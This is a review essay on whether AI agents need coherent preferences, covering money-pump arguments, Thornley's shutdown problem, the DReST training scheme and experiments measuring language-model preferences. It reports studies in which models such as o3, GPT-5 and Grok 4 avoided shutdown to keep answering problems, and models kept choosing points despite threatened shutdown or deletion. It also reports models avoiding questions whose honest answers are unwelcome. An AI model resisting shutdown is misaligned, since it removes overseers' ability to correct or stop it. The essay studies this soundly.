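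An owner who sees the agent pay three fees and get nothing in return has a reason to change it, however the agent evaluates the fees. But owners want agents to serve the owners' preferences, which isn't the same as wanting agents to be coherent. In one of Grace's examples, an AI has coherent preferences but consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays. If you had refused to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then bought one for $15 because it was Tuesday, you would want to change it. Conversely, an owner who only offers the software agent two contracts at a time could be satisfied with its circular preferences. Competition can remove an incoherent agent even if nobody objects to its preferences, but only if the incoherence puts it at a disadvantage.

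Grace also argues that becoming more coherent tends to make a system more goal-directed. She accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, but argues that some behaviours are more likely than others once a system becomes more coherent. For example, a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to end up valuing a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones than to end up wanting to ride a dolphin. She adds that the creature will waste less effort, much as a company gets further in any direction if it stops alternating between three chief executives with different plans.

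None of this establishes how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Grace notes that people still show Allais's pattern of preferences after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. AI Impacts allows that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

### Would an advanced system avoid exploitation?

The philosopher Adam Bales reconstructs the predictive argument for artificial general intelligence, by which he means systems at least roughly comparable to humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The argument has three premises:

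- Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, an agent that violates it will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
- Avoidance: artificial general intelligence will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that these systems behave as if they maximised expected utility helps us to predict what they will do.

Bales rejects all three. He says the argument from exploitability fails because nobody has found a money pump for continuity, only an almost-pump in which an agent pays a fixed price to avoid ever smaller risks. He doubts that advanced systems would avoid even the almost-pump. A system designed to promote wellbeing might assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and so pay some finite amount to remove any chance of it. A swindler could ask such a system for £100 to prevent infinite suffering, but the system would have to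 consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere, so it might well refuse.

One could repair the argument by dropping continuity, since formal models exist for agents that don't satisfy it, or by keeping it as a simplifying assumption. Bales accepts the money-pump arguments for the other three axioms, including completeness, so he concedes more than Thornley does.

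The argument that advanced AI will avoid being exploitable is that developers, market selection and AI systems themselves will push strongly towards competence, and being exploitable interferes with competence. Bales replies that some institutions under strong competitive pressure are exploitable. A company board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X even if every member has transitive preferences. Companies keep voting this way, presumably because the cycles do little harm or the benefits of voting outweigh the harm. He also mentions evidence that many nonhuman animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. An intelligent agent can care about more distinctions, which gives it more opportunities to be inconsistent.

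Immunity to money pumps is less useful than it looks, even when an agent meets a trader who wants to exploit it, because such traders usually have other methods. Fraudsters give people false information, and skilled investors profit from knowing more than others. These methods work just as well on agents that satisfy all four axioms.

Immunity also has drawbacks. Developers could spend the effort it takes on something else, such as teaching the system to understand financial markets. Maximising expected utility over a detailed description of the world is computationally intractable, and some researchers argue that even behaving as if one did so is intractable. Bales thinks a system could avoid this problem by approximating or by using a coarser description, though it would then miss some of the world's complexity.

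The most interesting drawback he identifies arises when an AI with circular preferences trains its own successor. Suppose the software agent gives its replacement the consistent ranking A, B, C. The replacement will pay to swap C for A, but the original agent prefers C to A, so it would see the replacement as paying for something worse. If the agent reversed one of its other preferences instead, the replacement would pay for a different swap that the original considered bad. An agent that corrects itself faces the same problem, since its later self will act on the reversed preference. This supports Grace's doubt about whether an incoherent agent should want to reform.

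The agent might still accept this drawback if it expected to lose more through circular trades. Bales claims only that the drawbacks of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits, and his examples of boards and governments support this claim but don't prove it. A machine might be able to remove its inconsistencies much more easily than a board can change its constitution.

Coherence alone doesn't predict what a system will do, because any behaviour fits some utility function. To predict anything, we have to know something about which utility functions advanced systems are likely to have. Bales suggests studying what current training techniques produce, or assuming that simple functions are more likely. But then much of the prediction comes from what we know about the system's goals.

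Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) show how much depends on such assumptions. They consider an agent that maximises expected reward and is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training perfectly. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent can shut down or go on to other unfamiliar states, including one that it can revisit again and again. If a reward function favours shutting down, swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for the revisitable state produces a function that favours carrying on, provided the agent cares enough about later rewards. So at most half of the functions favour shutdown, and the share falls as the number of revisitable states grows.

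In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the assumption that the reward functions are equally likely, because systems learn general lessons from training. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even though albino snakes never came up in training.

Bales makes a weaker prediction, that the pressure to be competent will push advanced AI towards approximating an agent that can't be exploited, especially in situations it is likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. This doesn't imply that the approximation will be close, and Bales recommends using expected utility theory as one model among several. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a forum post from 2023, is more sceptical. It argues that no human or other animal is strongly coherent and that deep learning seems unlikely to produce systems that are.

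### Leaving out an axiom on purpose

If no axiom binds every agent, a designer may build an agent that violates one. Even if rationality requires all four axioms, the designer could have a more important reason to leave one out. Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that if safety somehow called for an incoherent design, building it might be possible but difficult, because developers would have to resist both the pressures that shaped the agent and any pressure the agent applied to itself.

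Thornley proposes dropping the completeness requirement so that people can switch AI systems off. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad describes Thornley's proof that this is difficult for agents that satisfy several familiar conditions, including transitivity, and don't care, for its own sake, whether they interfere with the button. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to press the button if it prefers what happens afterwards.

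Suppose the software agent assigns a utility of 10 to carrying on and 4 to shutting down. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone will press it. The agent can reduce this to 10% by interfering, or raise it to 90% by trying to press the button itself.

| Action | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 · 4 + 0.5 · 10 = 7 |
| Try to prevent pressing | 0.1 · 4 + 0.9 · 10 = 9.4 |
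| Try to press it | 0.9 · 4 + 0.1 · 10 = 4.6 |

The agent will try to stop the button from being pressed. Its designer could give both outcomes the same utility, but the agent would again have a reason to interfere if carrying on let it process one more contract.

A preferential gap can remain when one option is improved. Thornley therefore proposes agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he abbreviates to POST. A trajectory, or history, is a complete sequence of the agent's actions and their results. The software agent would prefer finishing five jobs before shutting down tonight to finishing four, and prefer finishing fifty jobs by the end of the week to finishing forty. But it would have no preference between five jobs tonight and fifty by the end of the week, and it would still have none if the fifty became fifty-one.

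Suppose this agent could block the button by giving up one job. However long it then ran, it would do one job fewer than it could have done in that time. Blocking the button would also make a longer run more likely, but the agent has no preference about that, so it has a reason to leave the button alone. This argument requires more than POST, which covers only definite histories. The agent must also compare gambles one length at a time.

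### Training an agent to have the gap

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, train agents of this kind by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour to earn more reward. Their agents move around a small grid, collect coins, and can press a button that makes the game last longer.

The reward function, called DReST, discounts the reward for repeating histories of the same length. In a simplified version, an agent's reward is the number of coins it collects divided by the most it could have collected in a game of that length, and each repetition of a length reduces the reward by a tenth. An agent that plays four long games in a row earns at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 3.44. If it plays two long games and two short ones, it can earn up to 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.8. An agent that can't remember its earlier games therefore does best to choose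 a length at random and collect as many coins as it can in that time.

Cullen and colleagues evaluate the trained agents on two measures. Neutrality measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) · log₂ Pr(l)

With two possible lengths, an agent scores 1 if it chooses each half of the time, about 0.47 if it chooses the longer game 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the longer game. For each length, the number of coins the agent is expected to collect is divided by the most that any policy could expect to collect. Usefulness is the average of these fractions over the lengths the agent chooses, and its maximum is 1.

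Thorstad reports that the trained agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can produce the intended pattern of choices. It is weaker evidence about advanced systems, because the agents in the grid have few actions available. The measures also cover only behaviour, so an agent that chooses each length half of the time might have a preferential gap between them or be indifferent. Only further tests with slightly improved options could distinguish the two.

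### What the gap costs

Thorstad objects that Usefulness leaves out much of what people want from an agent. In one of his grids, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. The agent can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one. An ordinary trained agent often learns to press the button every time and collects two coins. An agent with perfect Neutrality presses it half the time and collects 1.5 on average. Both have a Usefulness of 1. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would collect 50.5 on average and the other agent 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

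Thorstad compares the neutral agent with someone who argues that they shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they'd be better off not paying. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the neutral agent collects what it can in each length of game without considering that it could make the game longer.

The comparison works better as a criticism of the design than of the agent. The tax dodger cares about staying out of jail, so they have ignored something that matters to them. The neutral agent doesn't prefer a longer game, so it can ignore the game's length without acting against any of its preferences. The missing coins are a loss to the agent's owner, who has to decide whether to accept that loss in exchange for an agent that will let people switch it off. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax.

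The tax also affects whether the design would last. The agent has no reason of its own to fill the gap, but its maker does if customers want more coins, and rival companies could gain an advantage by selling agents without the gap. So the gap could disappear through Grace's other two routes, selection by makers and competition, even if it never exposes the agent to a sure loss.

Whether the tax is worth accepting depends partly on how likely AI systems are to resist shutdown without such a design. Thorstad is particularly concerned with cases in which an agent's carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. He argues that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. An agent that received such a request would learn that people expect something bad to happen if it continues. If it cares about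 human preferences, it might also mind ignoring the request, and then it would no longer be indifferent to interfering with the button. Thornley could reply that reliably making an agent care about human preferences is difficult, but Thorstad thinks that resisting an emphatic warning of catastrophe would require a much greater failure than not always doing what people want.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen language models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. The researchers gave the models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown and answered more problems in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer instruction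 reduced Grok 4's rate to 67%, and telling it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced it to 2%.

Thorstad takes these results as some evidence that AI systems resist shutdown in some situations, but not that they would do so when resisting would cause a catastrophe. The task involved no serious harm, and the models' behaviour depended heavily on the instructions. A group at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how they should shut themselves down. This suggests that at least part of the behaviour came from conflicting or unclear instructions rather than a settled preference for carrying on. That explanation fits Grok 4 less well, since it still avoided shutdown in most runs after the researchers clarified what they wanted.

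### Absolute constraints

Other designs leave out continuity. Mitchell Barrington proposes training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. He argues that this could prevent some of the worst outcomes and make systems easier to correct, without making them irrational or pressuring them to become expected-value maximisers.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats departures from the standard theory as necessary for safety. It models shutdown as a game in which a person tells a robot what they prefer and whether they want it to shut down, and the robot tries to satisfy those preferences. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another, which the continuity axiom rules out.

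For example, a designer could have the software agent compare options first by the probability that it obeys a shutdown request, and use the number of jobs done only to break ties. Let X be obeying and finishing fifty jobs, Y obeying and finishing five, and Z disobeying and finishing five hundred. The agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Continuity requires it to prefer some gamble between X and Z over a guaranteed Y, but it prefers Y to every gamble that includes a chance of Z.

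Real actions nearly always carry some small chance of going wrong, so this rule could make the agent useless. It would give up any number of jobs to lower its chance of disobeying from two in a trillion to one in a trillion. If the designer told it to ignore chances below some threshold, it might take a thousand risks, each just below the threshold, that together make disobedience likely. An absolute constraint therefore also needs a rule for combining risks over time, which dropping continuity doesn't provide.

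### Whose standard should an AI meet?

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that expected utility theory is a poor norm for AI as well as for people. In their view, rational agents need not satisfy its axioms, and anyone who represents values with a single utility function overlooks the possibility that some are incommensurable. They also point out that the theory includes no standard for which preferences are acceptable. The software agent that ranks contract D highest could satisfy all four axioms, even though that contract takes machines away from a hospital.

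"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems should meet standards appropriate to their social roles, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, instead of being aligned with people's preferences, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. An agent that buys computing time for a company might have to stay within its budget, tell the company about close decisions, and refuse contracts that endanger others. Its role might also require some coherence, since the company could reasonably expect it not to pay for three swaps that leave it with what it already had.

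A defender of expected utility could reply that the agent still must weigh these standards when they conflict, and that if it does so consistently, some utility function will describe its choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could accept this for any role whose standards settle every comparison between options. The utility function would then describe what the standards require, and the agent's reason to refuse contract D would still be the danger to the patients.

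## Whether language models have coherent preferences and act on them

The software agent that ranks contract A first but always signs C has a consistent ranking but doesn't act on it. Researchers who study language models therefore have to find out both whether a model's choices form a consistent ranking and whether its behaviour follows that ranking when something depends on it. Consistency is easier to measure, because a researcher can ask a model to choose between two descriptions several thousand times.

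### Counting cycles

A common measure of consistency is the share of sets of three options in which a model's pairwise choices form a cycle. Suppose a model chooses between every pair of five tasks: writing a metaphor, explaining a concept, sorting words, converting temperatures and recommending a laptop. There are ten pairs and ten sets of three. The model picks the task listed earlier in nine of the pairs, but picks recommending a laptop over writing a metaphor. Those two tasks form a cycle with each of the other three, so the share is three in ten.

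| Task | Pairs it wins | Sets of three in which it beats both others |
|---|---|---|
| Write a metaphor | 3 | 3 |
| Explain a concept | 3 | 3 |
| Sort words | 2 | 1 |
| Convert temperatures | 1 | 0 |
| Recommend a laptop | 1 | 0 |

A set of three tasks has no cycle exactly when one task beats the other two. A task that wins w pairs beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 sets. Summing over all the tasks gives 7 sets without a cycle, so the other 3 of the 10 sets are cyclic, a rate of 30%.

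Comparisons among three tasks can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that flipped a coin for every pair would produce cycles 25% of the time on average. The model in the example has a higher cycle rate than that because of a single odd choice between its top and bottom tasks. If the odd choice had been between two tasks adjacent in its ranking, such as explaining a concept over writing a metaphor, there would have been no cycles, only a different ranking. A cycle rate therefore means little unless it comes from a large number of comparisons.

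A low rate of cycles also doesn't show that a model's choices depend on the content of the options. A model that always picked the shorter description would never produce a cycle, as long as no two descriptions had the same length.

### Rankings from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They tested five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at least eighteen open ones. They asked most questions ten times and with the outcomes in both orders.

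In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the three-way comparisons were cyclic. The rate was lower in models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The researchers also fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, an outcome's utility varies from one question to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

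where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The fitted utilities predicted comparisons that the researchers had held back, and did so more accurately for more capable models.

An agent can make transitive choices without choosing as if it maximised expected utility, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about lotteries. If $100 has a fitted utility of 1 and $0 has a fitted utility of −1, an even chance of each should have a utility of 0. The average difference between a lottery's fitted utility and the expected utility of its prizes shrank as models became more capable. This result is relevant to the independence axiom, but the average difference could be small even if models showed a pattern like Allais's, which appears only in particular comparisons.

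Forced choices can't test whether a model's preferences are complete, because an agent that can't compare two options still has to pick one. One study used decisiveness as a proxy for completeness and found that larger models more consistently chose the same outcome when asked repeatedly. But consistent choices don't establish completeness, since a person who can't compare an apple with an orange might also take the apple every time.

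To test whether the rankings depend on wording, the researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the same questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasing and option labels, and after long passages of unrelated programming work. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions. However, they changed a great deal when a prompt told a model to answer as a particular politician. The correlation between the utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump was only 0.13. One model can therefore produce several different rankings, and a test without such a prompt measures only the default one.

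The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activations, with more success in larger models. This matters if preferences are mental states, because it suggests the models represent something like a ranking. It doesn't establish that the representation causes their choices.

### Picking whichever option comes first

Language models sometimes choose an option because of where it appears in the prompt. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" whichever option came first. It consistently took the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o picks "A" when it is indifferent. They treated the two options in such cases as equally preferred, which made the fitted utilities more accurate.

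The car example doesn't show whether GPT-4o is indifferent or has a preferential gap. An indifferent model should take the money at $3,001, but the jumps to $1,000 and $10,000 are too big to show whether GPT-4o would do so.

By contrast, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, counted cycles in models' choices without correcting for position. They tested twenty models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In their view, choices that form a cycle are incoherent whether the cause is an inconsistent ranking or a habit of picking the first option.

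In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, each model chose which question to answer from each of 900 pairs. The pairs formed 2,400 sets of three questions, and random choices would make about 600 of these cyclic. More capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Without the six models with the strongest position bias (a tendency to choose by an option's position), the correlation was still −0.60, but the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. In an experiment with professional tasks, the correlation without the most biased models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Some of the apparent rise in coherence may therefore be a decline in position bias.

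Whether the habit of picking the first option is incoherent depends on how strong it is. An agent that is indifferent between three tasks can pick whichever comes first and still satisfy transitivity. If a researcher offers the tasks in pairs, in random order, and records every pick as a strict preference, the same agent will appear to have cyclic preferences 25% of the time. But Llama 3.3 70B did more than break ties. Its odds of picking the first of two equally attractive professional tasks were 257 to 1, so the second would have had to be far more attractive to be chosen. The model's preferences were badly incoherent if preferences are dispositions to choose, but if they are mental states, it may have had a consistent ranking that the order of the options overrode.

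Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Yamin and colleagues, from 2026, which found only moderate coherence in the choices of language models.

### Trading points against shutdown

A model that ranks outcomes consistently might still ignore how large they are. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tests this with a game in which a model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points. The prompt contains an instruction to maximise points and a warning that choosing 3 will have a bad consequence, rated from 0 to 10 in severity, such as shutdown, deletion, more human oversight or less computing power. In another version, choosing 2 earns the model some free time. The study covered eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six kinds of consequence, with each question asked 50 times at each level of severity.

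In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, severity had a statistically significant effect on how often the model chose 3. The study classed only 5 combinations (10.4%) as showing meaningful coherence and 26 (54.2%) as showing no trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point under any threat of deletion, but kept choosing 3 however severe the threat of shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing 3 under threats of deletion up to about the middle of the severity scale.

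These figures measure something different from the cycle rates in *Utility Engineering*, so they don't contradict the low rates found there. A model that always chooses 3 may give more weight to points, or to the instruction to maximise them, than to a shutdown in a hypothetical game, and its preferences could still satisfy all four axioms. For the same reason, an agent that never trades reliability for price isn't incoherent, though it may violate continuity.

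The criteria for coherence were also strict. A change counted as gradual or as a clean switch only if the share of 3s never reversed direction across the steps from 0 to 10. With 50 answers at each step, a single extra 3 could break the pattern. GPT-4o's choices depended heavily on how severe a capability restriction was, but Mikaelson and colleagues classed this as a weak trade-off because the change was irregular.

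They also tested whether models avoid shutdown only to earn points in later rounds, by adding a line to the prompt saying that the round was the last. They report that the results did not fit a purely strategic explanation. In every version, though, the model only had to print a digit, and nobody actually shut it down.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues tried to make the models' choices have consequences. Each model wrote "A" or "B" on the first line of its reply and then had to do the task it had picked. The researchers therefore call the results revealed preferences, and they criticise earlier studies for relying on what models say they would prefer.

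One experiment offered models a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as 20 or 40 items. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, even when the researchers compared tasks that required the same amount of output. A preference for writing less would not explain this difference by itself. The difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that don't, though the second figure was not statistically significant.

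Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion and find it surprising, since developers train models to do dull work for their users. But the tedious tasks, unlike the creative ones, have correct answers, so a model that chose 80 temperatures over 160 might have been trying to avoid mistakes rather than tedium.

In the experiment with 900 pairs, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The 200 questions, 180 of them from Quora, covered ten categories. Models tended to choose questions about explaining concepts and solving technical problems, and to avoid those about recommending products and making ethical judgements. A model's favourite and least favourite categories were typically over 600 points apart on the Elo scale, which is used in chess ratings. A 600-point gap means the model would choose the favourite about 97% of the time.

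In a further analysis of 514 questions, models tended to avoid those whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The effect was about 310 points, which means that, all else equal, they would pick such a question only about one time in seven. This looks like a preference that could affect users, because a model that would rather not tell someone an unpleasant truth might also avoid telling it when it has no other question to choose.

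The third experiment used 180 professional tasks from GDPval, a set of realistic work assignments that OpenAI published. Each model made 720 choices between tasks from different sectors. Technical and scientific work ranked highest and real estate lowest. The researchers stopped each reply after 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, to save money, but they didn't tell the models this before the choices were made.

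Requiring the model to do the task it chooses prevents it from picking one task and doing the other. But this gives the model a reason to choose carefully only if it has a preference about which task it does, which is part of what the experiment was supposed to find out. Because the model chooses and starts work in the same reply, the experiment also can't show whether its ranking predicts what it does later or in other settings.

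Better evidence for this comes from essays the models wrote on topics of their choice. Each model wrote 20, and another language model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative". The researchers then had a model write 20 questions that such writing could answer, and added them to the 180 from Quora. Nearly every model preferred these questions to all nine categories of Quora questions. So what the models wrote freely predicted which questions they chose.

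This result is weakened by the fact that a language model wrote all 20 new questions and people wrote the other 180, so the models may have preferred something about the wording. The researchers tried to prevent this by imitating the casual style of real questions. They acknowledge more generally that their labels may correlate with what the models actually respond to.

The interest in contemplation also didn't carry over to every setting. When the researchers gave models free time with a computer terminal and web access, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Wang and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Zhou and Ackerman, who tested whether models would do better work in exchange for outcomes they prefer and found no reliable effect.

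### The same model in a different setting

A stricter test is to measure a model's preferences in one setting and see whether they predict its choices in another. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models whether they accepted a general principle, and then gave them specific cases. For example, a model that says it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five then has to decide whether a self-driving car should swerve. The researchers used 23 principles, with ten paraphrases of each, and measured the difference

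D = |P(follows the principle in the cases) − P(endorses the principle)|

A model that endorsed a principle in all ten paraphrases but followed it in 63% of the cases would have a D of 0.37. The average D was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of this difference isn't inconsistency. In one variant the car would kill two people to save five, and someone can consistently accept sacrificing one person but not two. Another general question was whether people value looks over money when choosing a partner. The model then had to play Peter and choose between two women, but Peter's choice needn't match what the model believes about people in general. Wang and colleagues add that a hypothetical dilemma doesn't reveal a preference, because the model isn't really controlling a car.

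Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they liked with how they spent their time. They asked Anthropic models what they would most like to talk about, then let them explore a virtual building with four rooms. One room contained letters about a model's favourite topics, and the others contained programming problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. Each model toured all four before choosing where to go, and in some conditions the researchers attached costs or rewards to the rooms.

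The researchers found that stated preferences and behaviour broadly agreed, but more closely in some models and conditions than in others. In a second experiment, models' answers to a wellbeing questionnaire changed when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning. The room experiment is closer to ordinary action than a forced choice between two options, since the model has to move about and can leave. But the models could read previews of the letters, so they may have recognised the topics they had named and gone to them to be consistent.

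A gap between stated preferences and behaviour may also come from poor decision-making. An agent that contributes nothing to a common fund may not care about others, or it may have failed to think ahead. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate preferences and decision-making errors together. They tested three open models from 2026, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model took fifteen tests of the kind economists use to measure people's concern for others and for the environment, and played three games with a partner whose strategy was given in the prompt.

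The model of the player has a utility function with weights for money, inequality and the environment, and a parameter for how much the player cares about its own money relative to its partner's. Other parameters allow for short-sighted planning, repeating the last move and random lapses. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β · value), where β measures how reliably the player picks the better action. If one action has value 1 and another has value 0, a player with β = 2 picks the better one 88% of the time. The other 12% of its choices don't count as evidence that it prefers the worse action.

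All three models gave about equal weight to their own money and their partner's in the tests, but almost all the weight to their own in the games. Suppose that contributing a token returns 0.4 tokens to the player and gives 0.8 to the partner, so the player loses 0.6. If the player weights both payoffs equally, contributing is worth 0.5 · (−0.6) + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.1, and it should contribute. If it weights only its own payoff, contributing is worth −0.6, and it should keep the token. The models also gave less weight to the environment in the games than in the tests.

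Short-sightedness can't fully explain the difference, because even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the tests predicted. But parameters fitted to one game did help to predict choices in the others. Predictions of the chosen action based on these parameters were usually at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the model acted perfectly on the priorities in its prompt.

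These results fit Kim's suggestion that people construct preferences for the problem at hand. A model could have fairly stable preferences across games but different ones when it fills in a questionnaire. Perhaps the word "game" leads it to play to win, though Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game and didn't test this. They also caution that their method can't guarantee a unique way to separate what a model values from how well it chooses.

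### Conforming to a requirement and being bound by it

Experiments like these can show how closely a model's choices conform to a coherence requirement for a given set of options and prompts. If fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's three-way comparisons are cyclic, its choices come close to satisfying transitivity over those outcomes. The figure doesn't imply that GPT-4o ought to get rid of the remaining cycles. Even if Southwood and Kolodny agreed on the experimental results, Southwood would say that GPT-4o has a reason to get rid of them, provided that it has attitudes at all, and Kolodny would say that it has none.

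Having coherent preferences also does not oblige a model to act on them. Mazeika and colleagues estimated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If coherent preferences created an obligation to act on them, GPT-4o would be obliged to make that trade. The researchers instead treat such values as something developers should correct. Separately, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly.

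The measurements bear on whether transitivity could be a norm for a language model, because language models, unlike the agent that stores one number for each contract, do make cyclic choices. It is unclear whether such a cycle is a mistake in the model's thinking or more like the effect of a power surge on a calculator. Wang and colleagues found that models that reason before answering have less position bias on average, perhaps because they consider both options more fully. That would suggest that models can avoid at least some of the errors by thinking, although models that reason first also differ from the others in other ways.

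A more direct experiment would be to show a model three of its own choices that form a cycle and check whether it changes one. On Worsnip's account, a model that had these preferences and was fully aware of them would tend to give one up. But even if every model did so, this would show only that models are disposed to be coherent. Someone could accept that result and still doubt that anyone has a reason to be coherent.
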